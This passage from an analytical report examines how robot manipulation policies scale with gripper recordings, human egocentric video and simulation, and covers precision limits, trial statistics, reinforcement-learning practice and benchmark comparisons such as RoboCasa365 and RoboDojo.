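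Pretraining also helped on real robots. Wei and colleagues trained two versions of a model on the same 3,200 gripper demonstrations for each of four tasks: wiping a stain, folding a shirt, inserting a remote control into a box and sorting produce. Across 160 trials each, the version with the 4,000 hours of pretraining succeeded 69% of the time and the version without it 51%, a difference too large to attribute to chance. On the remote-control task, the pretrained version did better with 800 demonstrations than the other did with 3,200.

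Adding demonstrations of a single task eventually helps little. With a version of $\pi_{0.5}$ on the remote-control task, success rose from 37.5% with 400 gripper demonstrations to 85% with 3,200, then was 82.5% with 6,400. The last two results differ by one trial out of 40, so success may have levelled off or may still be rising slowly. Either way, the second 3,200 demonstrations added very little, much as Lin and colleagues found with repeated demonstrations.

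The same study offers the strongest evidence that gripper recordings can replace teleoperation in post-training too. The researchers post-trained three kinds of model on either gripper demonstrations or teleoperated ones. Across all three, the models succeeded in 297 of 480 trials with each source, even though the teleoperated data came from the room where the tests took place. But the policies with gripper data had about 3,200 demonstrations per task, compared with about 300 from teleoperation, so each gripper recording probably contributed less. The robot also had the same gripper and wrist cameras used for the recordings, which made the transfer easier than it would be to a different hand. Two of the three models had already been pretrained on other data, so the result doesn't show that robot data is unnecessary at every stage.

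### Repeating the same recordings

A company that runs short of new recordings can train on the old ones again. Astribot's *Mind to Hand* (2025) tests a formula for how much this helps, borrowed from research on language models. It uses teleoperated recordings rather than gripper data, but the same problem arises with either. The error is

$$L = \frac{B}{D'^{\beta}} + E, \qquad D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1-e^{-R/R^{*}}\right),$$

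where $U$ is the amount of unique data, $R$ the number of times training repeats it after the first pass, and $D'$ the equivalent amount of new data. $E$ is the floor, $B$ sets the scale of the error and $\beta$ is the exponent. The constant $R^{*}$ sets how quickly repetition loses its value.

Suppose $R^{*}$ is 5, a number chosen only for illustration. A dataset of 20,000 hours, repeated five times after the first pass, would then be as useful as about 83,000 hours of new recordings, although the model would have processed 120,000 hours. More repetition could never raise the equivalent above 120,000 hours of new recordings, so extra computing power can replace new recordings only up to a limit.

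Astribot trained its model repeatedly on recordings of a robot picking items off a table and putting them in a container. The formula's predictions closely matched the validation error. The main text doesn't give the fitted values of $\beta$ or $R^{*}$, and Astribot didn't test in this experiment whether lower error made the robot succeed more often. Changing the lighting and viewpoint in the validation images sharply raised the error of a model trained only on the original images. Training on altered images made this increase smaller, but like Ji and colleagues' converted recordings, altered images add no new grasps or tasks.

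The formula also can't describe overfitting, because its predicted error always falls with more repetition. In Xiaomi's experiment, however, the error of the two models with the least data eventually rose. So the formula may work over the range that Astribot tested but still underestimate the error of a large model that goes through a small dataset many times.

It is also unclear how much of a dataset is unique. In another stage of training, Astribot used software to compare the paths of the robot's arms in recordings with the same instruction, and discarded any that overlapped too closely with another. By that standard, two recordings of the same reach for the same cup count as one, and a company may have far fewer hours of unique data than total hours.

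## Whether video of human hands can replace robot data

Egocentric video doesn't require a special gripper, so it could become the most plentiful source of new recordings. But before a robot can learn from it, software has to estimate the hands' movements and convert them into robot actions.

### From video to robot movements

The camera moves whenever the person's head does, so a hand resting on a table appears to slide across the picture. Software corrects for this with a technique called SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping), which infers the camera's path from the way fixed objects shift between frames. Another program estimates where the joints of each hand are relative to the camera. Combining the two gives the wrist's movement through the room:

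$$W_t = T_t H_t,\qquad \Delta W_t = W_0^{-1}W_t.$$

Here $T_t$ is the camera's position and orientation in the room at time $t$, $H_t$ is the wrist's position and orientation relative to the camera, and $\Delta W_t$ is how far the wrist has moved and turned since the start of the action chunk. This motion doesn't depend on where the person was looking, so it can serve as a command for a robot's arm.

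Finger movements are harder to transfer because human and robot hands have different joints. *EgoScale* (Zheng and colleagues) tracks 21 points on each human hand. For every frame, it then finds the joint angles that bring a 22-joint robot hand closest to the person's pose within the robot's limits, a step called retargeting. With pretraining on wrist movements alone, the robot did poorly on every task, often gripping tools too weakly or closing its hand too early. A simple gripper needs less detail. *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the distance between the thumb and index fingertip to set how far the gripper should open.

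These estimates are noisy, partly because fingers disappear behind whatever they are holding, and they don't capture what the person felt by touch. Much of the footage is also unusable. Ma and colleagues started with about 104,000 hours and kept 50,000 after selecting and filtering clips to remove idle stretches, hidden hands and sudden jumps in the estimated positions. Their sources also recorded wrist positions in different ways, and converting them all to one convention raised success in randomized simulated scenes from 18.0% to 26.4% with the same 1,000 hours of video. So two companies with equal hours of footage may have very different amounts of useful data.

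### EgoScale's robot trials

Zheng and colleagues collected 20,854 hours of video covering 9,869 scenes and 6,015 tasks, much of it from shops, repair businesses and homes. They pretrained copies of a VLA on about 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of this video. They then post-trained each copy on five tasks for a robot with two humanlike hands: rolling up a T-shirt, taking one card from a deck and sorting it, moving fruit with tongs, unscrewing a bottle cap, and transferring liquid with a syringe. They used 100 teleoperated demonstrations for each task except the T-shirt, which had 20.

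Average task completion rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours to 0.71 with 20,000. The score includes partial credit, so a robot that grasps a bottle and turns the cap without removing it gets 0.6. If these tests used the same number of trials as the study's main comparison, each average comes from roughly 100 trials and has a margin of error of up to about 0.1. The overall rise is therefore too large to be chance, but the gain from one amount of data to the next could be mostly noise.

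The score rises by about 0.095 per doubling, a rate that would take it past a perfect score of 1 at around 170,000 hours. If the shortfall from a perfect score instead follows a power law, its exponent is about 0.29, close to the 0.30 for failures in Xiaomi's gripper trials, though partial credit makes the two hard to compare.

The 50 hours of matched human data and 4 hours of robot data in the study's headline results were used in an extra stage between pretraining and post-training, not in this scaling experiment. The extra stage teaches the model how human movements correspond to the robot's. Its data covers 344 tabletop tasks, with about 30 attempts by people and 5 by teleoperated robots per task, all recorded with the same cameras and motion trackers.

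The extra stage made the biggest difference when robot data was scarcest. With one robot demonstration and 100 matched human demonstrations, the full model scored 0.88 at folding a shirt. It scored 0.55 at unscrewing bottles, with one robot demonstration and 100 human ones for each of three bottles. Models that skipped either the large-scale pretraining or the matched data failed. Zheng and colleagues call these scores success rates, but their appendix describes partial-credit scoring for the same tests. Neither task was in the matched data, but related movements such as folding were, so one robot demonstration may not be enough for a completely unfamiliar kind of movement.

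### What EgoScale's formula can predict

EgoScale gives prediction error as $L = 0.024 - 0.003\ln D$, with $D$ in hours, but the formula produces impossible negative values unless $D$ is in thousands of hours. Rounding doesn't explain the problem, because with $D$ in hours, even the most favourable coefficients that round to 0.024 and 0.003 put the error at 20,000 hours slightly below zero.

NVIDIA's project page labels the five runs 1k, 2k, 4k, 10k and 20k, so the researchers may have fitted the curve to 1, 2, 4, 10 and 20 instead of the full numbers. If so, the curve gives sensible values, with the error falling by 37% over the measured range. *Towards a General Humanoid Loco-Manipulation Model via Egocentric Whole-Body Human Data Pretraining* (2026), which follows EgoScale's method, reports that a twentyfold increase in human data cut the error by 35.5% on one test set and 40.6% on another.

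With $D$ in thousands of hours, the line reaches zero at around 3 million hours. The table compares it with a power law that matches it at 1,000 and 20,000 hours, with an exponent of 0.157.

| Hours of video | Formula, $D$ in hours | Formula, $D$ in thousands | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| 4,000 | −0.001 | 0.020 | 0.019 |
| 20,000 | −0.006 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| 1,000,000 | −0.017 | 0.003 | 0.008 |
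| 10,000,000 | −0.024 | −0.004 | 0.006 |

The log-linear formula fits the five measured points almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.9983. But even if those points lay exactly on the log-linear line, the power law in the table would have an $R^2$ of about 0.99. The close fit is therefore weak evidence for choosing between the curves at a million hours, where the power law's error is more than twice the log-linear formula's.

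Hand-tracking mistakes are another reason for validation error to level off above zero when the data is human video. The "correct" movements in the validation set are estimated from video, so even a perfect model would disagree with them whenever the hand tracker was wrong. More hours of the same footage wouldn't remove this error, though better tracking could reduce it.

### DYNA-2's million hours

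Dyna Robotics has published results at the scale where EgoScale's line becomes doubtful. It pretrained copies of its DYNA-2 model on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 hours of human video, with the same mix of sources each time. The figures below come from Dyna's technical report, as summarized by MarkTechPost and republished by gmagazine. The last row is the average score on 14 real-robot tasks after post-training.

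| Measure | 1,000 hours | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on human video | 0.062 | 0.057 | 0.056 | 0.054 |
| Error on robot data, before any robot training | 0.180 | 0.174 | 0.124 | 0.117 |
| Average score on robots | 20% | 28% | 45% | 53% |

Between 10,000 and 1,000,000 hours, the error on human video fell by about 5%. EgoScale's line, with $D$ in thousands, predicts a fall of about 80%. This difference is a good reason not to extend EgoScale's line that far, although the comparison isn't a direct test because the two projects used different models and data.

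Dyna Robotics fitted power laws with exponents of 0.018 for human video and 0.071 for robot data. Even with the larger exponent, halving the error would take nearly 17,000 times as much video. The curve for robot data is also less smooth than the company's announcement suggests. Error fell by 3% with the first tenfold increase in data, 29% with the second and 6% with the third. Under a power law, it would have fallen by the same percentage each time. With only four points, it's hard to tell whether the error follows a power law or the model improved abruptly between 10,000 and 100,000 hours.

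The robots' average score rose by 8 points in the last step, which added 900,000 hours of video. Most of that gain seems to have come from sudden success at turning the lockbox key. If the average counts all 14 tasks equally, that task contributed over 6 points, and the other 13 would have risen from about 48% to 50% on average. Dyna's advertised improvement from 20% to 80–90% also comes from a single task, according to topicqueue.

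Over the full range, the shortfall from a perfect score shrank from 80 points to 47, which implies an exponent of about 0.08. If that trend continued, 10 million hours of video with the same robot data would raise the average only to about 61%.

The most promising result came from adding plain video, which has no hand tracking. With labelled human movements fixed at 50,000 hours, adding 50,000 hours of plain video cut the error on robot data from 0.340 to 0.120. Error on human video rose slightly, so the benefit was specific to robot transfer. The benefit shrank at larger scale. With 250,000 labelled hours, adding 750,000 hours of plain video only reduced the error from 0.10 to 0.084.

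Plain video probably can't replace hand-movement labels entirely. Ma and colleagues pretrained a model on 1,000 hours of video without these labels, and it later succeeded in 3.6% of trials in randomized simulated scenes. Adding labels to half of that footage raised the success rate to 16.3%. Their model and test differ from Dyna's, but both results are consistent with the idea that labels are necessary and that plain video makes them more useful.

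### Open-HumanWAM

*Open-HumanWAM* makes these claims much easier to check because its video, training code and models are public. The team, from several universities and NVIDIA, pretrained world-action models on 100 to 50,000 hours of human video. They post-trained each model on 50 simulated tasks, with 50 demonstrations per task, all recorded against a plain background. They ran 2,500 trials in each of three settings: the original scene, scenes with new backgrounds and tabletops, and scenes that also had clutter, different lighting and small changes in table height.

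| Human video | New backgrounds | Fully randomized scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2% | 7.7% |
| 100 hours | 49.1% | 21.5% |
| 5,000 hours | 62.4% | 32.2% |
| 50,000 hours | 73.2% | 42.9% |

In the original scene, success stayed between 87% and 89% regardless of the amount of human video, and was 87.9% with none. For this model, the video helped the robot cope with unfamiliar surroundings but hardly improved its handling of the tasks themselves. An earlier, weaker version of the model improved in the original scene from 71.2% with 100 hours of video to 80.0% with 10,000, so video may help more when the model has learned less from robot data.

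Ma and colleagues fit a log-linear curve to the gains, which works out to roughly 8 or 9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in video. A power law fitted to the failure rates in the same results has exponents of about 0.10 with new backgrounds and 0.05 in fully randomized scenes. Even with the larger exponent, halving the failures would take over 800 times as much video.

Some details of the method may affect the slope. The 50,000-hour model processed 16 times as many examples per training step as the 100-hour one, so its training used more computation as well as more data. The researchers chose this setup because small datasets stopped benefiting from longer training. They also saved several versions of each model and reported whichever did best on the test, which slightly inflates every score.

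The team also compared two series of datasets that grew in hours. One added new tasks and places as it grew, while the other covered the same 2,288 tasks and 2,953 scenes at every size. Success rose faster in the first series, and the researchers conclude that expanding variety along with hours brings larger gains. But both series end with the same 5,000-hour dataset, so the steeper curve must come mainly from a lower start, roughly 8 points lower at 100 hours, judging by the slope. That gap supports Lin and colleagues' finding that variety matters more than repetition, though it doesn't mean a company should start with a narrow dataset.

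On real robots, the benefits were also largest in unfamiliar conditions. The researchers tested the 50,000-hour model on stacking cups, folding towels, storing items in a drawer and tidying a desk, with 50 robot demonstrations per task. Pretraining raised average success from 57.5% to 87.5% in familiar conditions, and from 2.5% to 67.5% when they changed the tablecloth or lighting. Each average comes from only 40 trials, but the second gain is far too large to be chance.

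### How much robot data an hour of video can replace

Estimates of how much robot data an hour of human video can replace vary widely. Ma and colleagues found that 1,000 hours of human video prepared a model better than 5,000 hours of robot recordings in all three simulated settings. In *HumanScale* (2026), human video also gave lower prediction error than equal hours of robot data. But in *HumanNet* (2026), 1,000 hours of human video only roughly matched 100 hours of robot data.

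The number of hours of human video needed to replace an hour of robot data probably depends on how similar the robot data is to the final job. In Ma and colleagues' comparison, the robot recordings came from only a few datasets and were probably less varied than the human video. Experiments at Physical Intelligence suggest that an hour of recordings from the right robot doing the right task can be far more useful.

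In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues treated the human body as another type of robot body. They fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ on an equal mix of human video and recordings of a robot doing a similar job. In one test, the robot data showed eggs going into cartons, but only the human video showed someone sorting them by colour. Adding five hours of that video raised the robot's sorting accuracy from 57%, barely better than guessing, to 78%. In another test, three hours of human video from a kitchen unfamiliar to the robot raised its success rate at tidying a spice rack in that kitchen from 32% to 71%.

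Human video helped only when the model had already learned from varied robot data. Kareer and colleagues repeated the tests with copies of the model pretrained on different fractions of the variety in their robot data. Human video didn't help with none or a quarter of that variety, but it helped a lot with three quarters or more, and adding data from other types of robot helped further. The researchers think varied pretraining leads the model to represent human and robot hands in similar ways. In their plots of the model's internal activity, human and robot data formed separate clusters when variety was low and overlapped more as it increased.

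EgoScale seems to contradict this, since its model learned from human video before it had seen any robot data. The difference is probably the amount of video. Kareer and colleagues had only 14 hours across four tasks, too little for a model to learn how hands work in general, so it had to learn that from robot data. EgoScale had over 20,000 hours, so its model needed robot data only to learn how to control a particular machine.

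Kareer and colleagues also compared human video with a similar amount of data from the target robot. Training on the video worked nearly as well for sorting eggs and tidying a dresser, but for clearing a table, the robot scored 25% with human video and 65% with its own data. Data from a different type of robot was also less effective than the target robot's data on that task. If human video is generally about as useful as data from another robot, it will reduce the need for target-robot data but not eliminate it.

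A robot can learn a narrow task without any robot data, though. In *HumanEgo* (2026), a robot trained on 30 minutes of human video served bread successfully 95% of the time, compared with 65% when the same policy was trained on 30 minutes of teleoperation. Teleoperation is slower, so half an hour of it contains less useful movement. We can't tell from this result whether one model could learn thousands of tasks this way.

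The larger models all still used robot data:

| Study or model | Human video | Robot data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 20,000 hours | 20 to 100 demonstrations per task | 0.71 average completion |
| Zheng and colleagues, with matched data | 20,854 hours, plus 50 matched and 100 demonstrations per shirt or bottle | 4 hours, plus one demonstration per shirt or bottle | 0.88 for shirts, 0.55 for bottles |
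| DYNA-2 | 1,000,000 hours | Up to 10 hours per task | 53% average score |
| Ma and colleagues, human pretraining | 50,000 hours | 50 demonstrations per task | 87.5% success, or 67.5% with visual changes |
| Ma and colleagues, mixed pretraining | 45,900 hours | 14,600 hours, with no further training for the task | 30.5% success |
| Kareer and colleagues, egg sorting | 5 hours | $\pi_{0.5}$'s pretraining data and recordings of a similar task | 78% sorting accuracy |

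Collecting ten hours of robot data for each of a thousand tasks would take 10,000 hours, about as much as $\pi_0$ used for pretraining. A well-funded company could collect that, so the remaining need for robot data is not a major obstacle to automating many common jobs.

General dexterity is a harder test because it includes tasks that nobody has demonstrated on the robot. The closest evidence comes from the mixed-pretraining model, which Ma and colleagues tested on 20 real-world tasks without further training, giving it a picture of the desired result for each. With robot data alone, it succeeded 20.0% of the time, and adding 45,900 hours of human video raised this to 30.5%. The total hours roughly quadrupled, but failures fell by only about an eighth. If an hour of human video counts the same as an hour of robot data, the scaling exponent for failures is about 0.10, close to the 0.095 that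 *HiFi-UMI* reported for prediction error on unfamiliar tasks.

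## How much data reliability and precision require

Many of the tasks in these experiments allow small errors. A robot can still fold a shirt well if it lays it down a centimetre out of place, but it can't plug in a charger that is a centimetre off. Most manual jobs also have to go right nearly every time. Tight tolerances and high reliability both increase the amount of data a robot needs, and the increase is largest when a job requires both.

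### The data cost of a tight fit

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, measured the cost of precision in simulation. In their main task, a robot arm pushes a square peg into a square hole, with a clearance between 10 mm and 4 mm. A script that knew the exact position of every object produced the demonstrations. The researchers trained a separate policy for each clearance and number of demonstrations, and did over 100 training runs across this and two other tasks. At every clearance, the failure rate roughly followed a power law,

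$$\log(1-S) = a\log N + b,$$

where $S$ is the success rate, $N$ the number of demonstrations, $a$ the exponent and $b$ a constant. Cutting failures to a tenth therefore takes $10^{1/|a|}$ times as much data.

| Clearance | Exponent | Data needed to cut failures to a tenth | Demonstrations for 50% success | Demonstrations for 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | −0.72 | 25 times as much | 350 | 3,300 |
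| 7 mm | −0.58 | 53 times | 630 | 10,000 |
| 6 mm | −0.49 | 110 times | 1,400 | 36,000 |
| 5 mm | −0.35 | 720 times | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| 4 mm | −0.19 | 180,000 times | 5,300 | 25 million |

The exponents are the researchers' own, and the last three columns follow from their fits. (They don't specify the base of their logarithms, but base 2 makes their formulas agree with each other and with the dataset sizes they mention.)

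Tightening the clearance from 10 mm to 4 mm multiplies the number of demonstrations a robot needs by 15 if it only has to succeed half the time, and by nearly 8,000 if it has to succeed 90% of the time. A forecast that used the multiplier for 50% success would therefore be far too optimistic about useful work.

The largest numbers in the table are extrapolations, since the dataset sizes Xu and colleagues give as examples run from 200 to 2,000 demonstrations. Because of rounding alone, the 180,000 figure could be as low as 130,000 or as high as 250,000. Each point on their curves also comes from a single training run, scored by averaging its three best evaluations, which makes every policy look slightly better than it is. The decline in the exponent is much better established than the 25 million figure.

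The exponents were even closer to zero when the arm had to stack slender blocks, ranging from −0.26 for the widest blocks to −0.06 for the narrowest. Even with the widest, cutting failures to a tenth would take about 7,000 times as much data. With the exponent of 0.30 estimated from Xiaomi's household trials, it would take about 2,200 times as much. If that trend held, raising Xiaomi's success rate from 75% to 97.5% would take over 40 million hours of gripper recordings.

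### A limit that more demonstrations can't pass

Xu and colleagues also fitted a formula for the number of demonstrations needed to reach a given success rate at each clearance $P$:

$$\log N = \frac{m}{P-c}+n.$$

The constants $m$ and $n$ depend on the target success rate, but $c$ does not. As the clearance shrinks towards $c$, the fraction grows without bound, and the number of demonstrations needed grows faster than exponentially. For the peg task, $c$ is 2.35 mm. By this formula, reducing the clearance from 4 mm to 3 mm would multiply the demonstrations needed for 90% success by about 100 million.

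The exponents in the table help explain what $c$ means. They are roughly proportional to the clearance minus 2.35 mm, so at a clearance of 2.35 mm the exponent would be about zero, and more demonstrations of the same kind would no longer help.

The limit isn't a fixed property of pegs and holes, however. The researchers changed one part of the set-up at a time and fitted $c$ again:

| Set-up | Limit $c$ |
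|---|---|
| Standard | 2.35 mm |
| Without the camera on the robot's wrist | 3.85 mm |
| More direct demonstrations | 1.27 mm |
| Less variation in the objects and their positions | 1.00 mm |

The wrist camera matters because it shows the gap between peg and hole up close. Without it, a 4 mm clearance is barely above the limit.

The result for demonstrations is more surprising. The standard script stopped at the entrance to the hole and corrected the peg's alignment twice, which gave it a success rate of about 98% at a clearance of 5 mm. The more direct script pushed the peg straight in and succeeded only about half the time. Policies trained only on its successful attempts had a much lower limit. The researchers think this is because the standard script's corrections were ambiguous. If the peg looks much the same before and after a correction, a policy that sees only the current image can't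 tell which movement comes next. Lazzati and colleagues made a similar argument about pauses.

So a company whose robots keep missing a tight fit might gain more from a better camera or clearer demonstrations than from a hundred times as many recordings. Touch sensors are another obvious thing to try, since a peg caught on the rim may look correctly aligned, but the study didn't test them.

The value of $c$ is less certain than the table suggests. The researchers did not train any peg policy at a clearance below 4 mm, so every limit in the table lies outside the measured range. The fits for 90% success also rely on the extrapolated dataset sizes. Their $R^2$ is high, at least 0.97, but each fit is based on only five clearances.

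It's also unclear how far the result applies to robot foundation models. Xu and colleagues trained a fairly small network for each task, only in simulation and without pretraining on other robot tasks. Network size can matter a lot, as their third task, rolling a ball through a target, shows. With a small network, success hardly depended on the amount of data ($R^2$ of 0.22), but with a larger one the power law fitted almost perfectly ($R^2$ of 0.99). A large pretrained model might have better exponents or a lower limit on the peg task too.

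Precision can also come from conventional control software, which factories have long used for tight fits without any demonstrations. A robot could use a learned policy to find and grasp a peg and conventional software to guide it through the last few millimetres, in line with Goldberg's proposal to combine the two.

### What robot trials can prove

Tests on real robots often consist of only ten trials per task. Seven successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%. That range is the 95% Wilson interval, which Xu and colleagues also use:

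$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed success rate, $n$ the number of trials, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence.

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reports a test of fine-tuned models on four tasks. In one task, refilling a printer with paper, Xiaomi's model succeeded in 70% of trials and the best rival in 20%. With ten trials per model, two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 7% of the time. Xiaomi's lead across all four tasks is much harder to attribute to chance because it is based on 40 trials per model.

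Halving the width of the uncertainty range around a measured success rate takes about four times as many trials. NVIDIA gives an example in which 1,030 trials measure a success rate of around 90% to within 2 percentage points, and says that most published benchmarks use too few trials to tell two policies apart.

Testing gets harder as robots improve. A tester needs about 2,300 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 98% and 99% reliability. Those trials would take about eight hours per policy for GEN-1's 12-second box folding, and 16 days of continuous running for a job like Xiaomi's suitcase-packing demonstration, which lasts over ten minutes.

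Some researchers do test on this scale. *A careful examination of large behavior models for multitask dexterous manipulation* compared policies over 1,800 real trials and more than 47,000 simulated ones. The comparisons were randomized and blind, so testers couldn't favour one policy by setting up its trials more carefully. The paper found that pretraining on many tasks made policies more successful and more robust.

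Public rankings can be less reliable. On RoboArena, volunteers compare pairs of policies on real robots, but some teams didn't finish their assigned evaluations. According to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, the site now marks models with few evaluations, including one from the Chinese startup Spirit that was competing for first place.

A run with no failures also leaves room for doubt. If a robot fails with probability $f$ and its trials are independent, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the run:

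$$(1-f)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad f\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Applying this to the unbroken runs that Generalist AI published for GEN-1 gives:

| Task | Length of run | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts | 86 | 3.4% |
| Packing phones | 100 | 3.0% |
| Folding boxes | 200 | 1.5% |
| Servicing robot vacuums | 200 | 1.5% |
| Packing blocks | 1,800 | 0.17% |

These limits assume that the company decided in advance which run to report. If it recorded many hours and published the best stretch, the true failure rate could be higher. A robot that fails on 2% of boxes has less than a 2% chance of folding the next 200 without a failure, but it has about a 25% chance of folding 200 in a row at some point in a session of 1,000. Generalist AI doesn't explain how it chose its runs.

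The trials in a run probably aren't fully independent either. They share the same robot, lighting and supply of boxes, so 200 successes are better evidence about the next box on that table than about boxes in another warehouse. A run "without intervention" may also include fumbles that the robot corrected by itself. That is fine for most customers, but it's a slightly easier standard than making every fold correctly on the first try.

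By the same rule, demonstrating 99.9% reliability takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and demonstrating 99.99% takes about 30,000. Small tests therefore couldn't show whether more data had made robots that reliable.

### What practice on a real robot adds

Practice gives a robot data on its own mistakes, which demonstrations by a competent person lack. Amin and colleagues used practice to roughly halve the failure rate on some of Physical Intelligence's hardest tasks. Halving failures with gripper recordings would take about ten times the data, at the exponent estimated from Xiaomi's trials. In the simulated peg task, halving failures would take 2.6 times as many demonstrations at a clearance of 10 mm and 38 times as many at 4 mm.

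In their reinforcement learning method, called RECAP, people label each of the robot's attempts as a success or a failure. A second network, the value function, learns from these attempts to predict how many steps the robot still needs to finish. Comparing its predictions before and after a movement gives the movement's "advantage":

$$A_t=\sum_{i=t}^{t+k-1}r_i+V(o_{t+k})-V(o_t).$$

In this formula, $o_t$ is what the robot observes at step $t$, $V$ is the predicted value, $r_i$ is the reward at each step, and $k$ is the number of steps between the two predictions. If each step has a reward of −1, a robot expected to need 100 more steps has a value of −100. If it is expected to need only 30 more after taking 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 30 + 100 = 20, which means the robot got 20 steps further than expected. If it instead dropped the cup during those 50 steps and is now expected to need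 120 more, the advantage is −70.

The policy then trains on all the attempts, including the bad ones, with an extra input that marks each movement as good or bad. When operators deploy the robot, they set that input to "good". Amin and colleagues prefer this to discarding bad attempts because the policy can learn from the contrast.

Practice can also make a robot faster than the people who taught it, because the value function rewards finishing sooner. After practice, Physical Intelligence's robot folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption, and assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging.

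Generalist AI reports that GEN-1 folds a box nearly three times as fast as $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ folded a similar one, though GEN-1 combined practice with many other changes. So even with practice, $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ folded boxes much more slowly than is possible.

Practice also has limits. Physical Intelligence's robots practise one task at a time and people label the results, so each added task requires more robot time and labelling. Practice works best once the robot sometimes succeeds, because a policy that always fails produces few good movements for the value function to identify. It can't supply information that the robot's sensors miss. It might help with ambiguous demonstrations like those in the peg task, but Xu and colleagues leave reinforcement learning for future work.

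Reliability on a valuable job could therefore improve much faster than a data-scaling curve predicts. This does not apply to general dexterity, which requires a robot to be reliable at most jobs before it has practised them.

### Broad tests in simulation

Robot models do much worse on broad tests than on tasks their developers chose and tuned them for. RoboCasa365 tests models on 50 tasks in simulated kitchens. Some are short, such as opening a drawer, and others have many steps. Sixteen of the multi-step tasks are not in the benchmark's training data.

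| System | All 50 tasks | Unfamiliar multi-step tasks | Source of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 16.9% | 1.2% | Official leaderboard |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 57.4% | 32.1% | Official leaderboard |
| Paimon-0 | 58.1% | 36.7% | Official leaderboard |
| Axiom-0 | 62.3% | 37.6% | Its developers |
| Auriga | 73.2% | 57.5% | Its developers, under different conditions |

The leaderboard scores are from 3 October 2026. For *Axiom-0*, Shu, Yang and colleagues (2026) started with Xiaomi's released model, trained it further on the benchmark's own demonstrations, and changed how it represents space and passes information to the part that generates movements. Success on unfamiliar multi-step tasks rose by 5.5 points with no other robot data, though some of the gain may come from the further training rather than the new design. Their model leads Paimon-0 by less than a point on those tasks, which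 is too little to mean much with 50 trials per task.

Averages also hide large differences between tasks. *ZimaBlue* (2026) reports that its model succeeded 90% of the time at scrubbing a cutting board but only 6% of the time at packing identical lunches, although both tasks were in the training data. Auriga failed all five of its attempts at packing the lunches.

Auriga works very differently from the other systems in the table. *Auriga Technical Report* (2026), by StellarEdge AI, describes software tools that let OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra control a robot without demonstrations. The tools use camera images to estimate where objects are, preview each movement, and stop the arm if it misses its target. On RoboCasa365, the system also gets the code that decides whether a task has succeeded, and live readings from that code. The tests used different kitchens from the official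 leaderboard's and only five trials per task. Auriga's 73.2% therefore isn't comparable with the leaderboard scores.

On RoboDojo, the simulated benchmark where Xiaomi's model scored 13.9%, progress has been even faster. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboDojo*, tested 30 policies and found that the best succeeded 8.8% of the time. Expert teleoperators succeeded 76% of the time under the same rules. Four months later, Auriga's developers reported 57.7%. The highest scores on each type of task come from different systems:

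| Type of task | Best on 3 July | Best by 1 November | Expert teleoperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 9.3% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Precision | 12.0% | 76.0% | 64.0% |
| Long sequences | 14.9% | 53.5% | 74.3% |
| Memory | 12.1% | 93.0% | 74.3% |
| Open-ended instructions | 1.7% | 63.1% | 79.8% |
| Best overall average | 8.8% | 57.7% | 76.0% |

More robot data can't explain Auriga's part of this jump, because it used none. Its developers also tested GPT-6 Astra moving objects directly, without the arm, and it succeeded in 76.2% of a sample of 210 trials. It succeeded 22.5% of the time with basic arm controls and 59.2% with Auriga's tools. On the precision tasks in that sample, the three figures were 65%, 2.5% and 50%. GPT-6 Astra's plans were usually right, but the arm often missed by a few millimetres. Better measurement and checking fixed much of that, which supports Xu and colleagues'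 view that data isn't the only way to improve precision.

GO-3 Nano Preview, which combines a planning model with a policy trained on robot data, scored 76% on precision. When the simulator changed the lighting, background, clutter and objects, its success rate on the generalization tasks fell by 32 points, compared with 7 for Auriga. So far, neither approach is best at both precision and coping with new surroundings.

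Treating 57.7% as three-quarters of the way to human performance would probably overstate the progress. Auriga's developers improved its tools over 13 rounds while tracking scores on RoboDojo itself, so some of the gain may not carry over to other tests. The simulator also pauses while GPT-6 Astra generates each response, up to 170 times per attempt, whereas real objects would keep moving during those delays.

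### Broad tests on real robots

RoboDojo also has a physical version with 18 tasks on three types of two-armed robot. Chen and colleagues trained ten policies on 100 demonstrations per task and tested each policy ten times per task. Three evaluators scored every trial without knowing which policy was running. The benchmark's organizers keep companies out of the official evaluation, so these scores are more independent than most in this field.

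The best policy, $\pi_{0.5}$, succeeded in 12.8% of its 180 trials. Spirit v1.5, a version of Spirit's model, succeeded in only one trial, though the model had done very well on RoboArena. Expert teleoperators succeeded every time with the same robots, so the hardware was good enough for these tasks and the failures came from the policies.

On one of the robots, $\pi_{0.5}$ did worse when the task required more precision. It stacked bowls in six of ten trials and stood bottles upright in five, but never inserted a charger. Lin and colleagues' robot unplugged chargers 90% of the time in unfamiliar places, but pulling a plug out takes much less accuracy than putting it in.

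These physical results are from July, before most of the gains in simulation, and each policy had only 100 demonstrations per task and no practice. Newer systems would probably do better. But Auriga's published tests are all in simulation, so it is unclear how much of its improvement would carry over to a real robot.

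## How fast the supply of training data can grow

In Xiaomi's trials, halving a robot's failures on familiar household jobs took about ten times the data, and the results on unfamiliar tasks suggest that they need far more. The timeline for general dexterity therefore depends on how quickly companies can multiply their training data. They can pay more people to record it, save it from robots already at work, or generate it in simulation.

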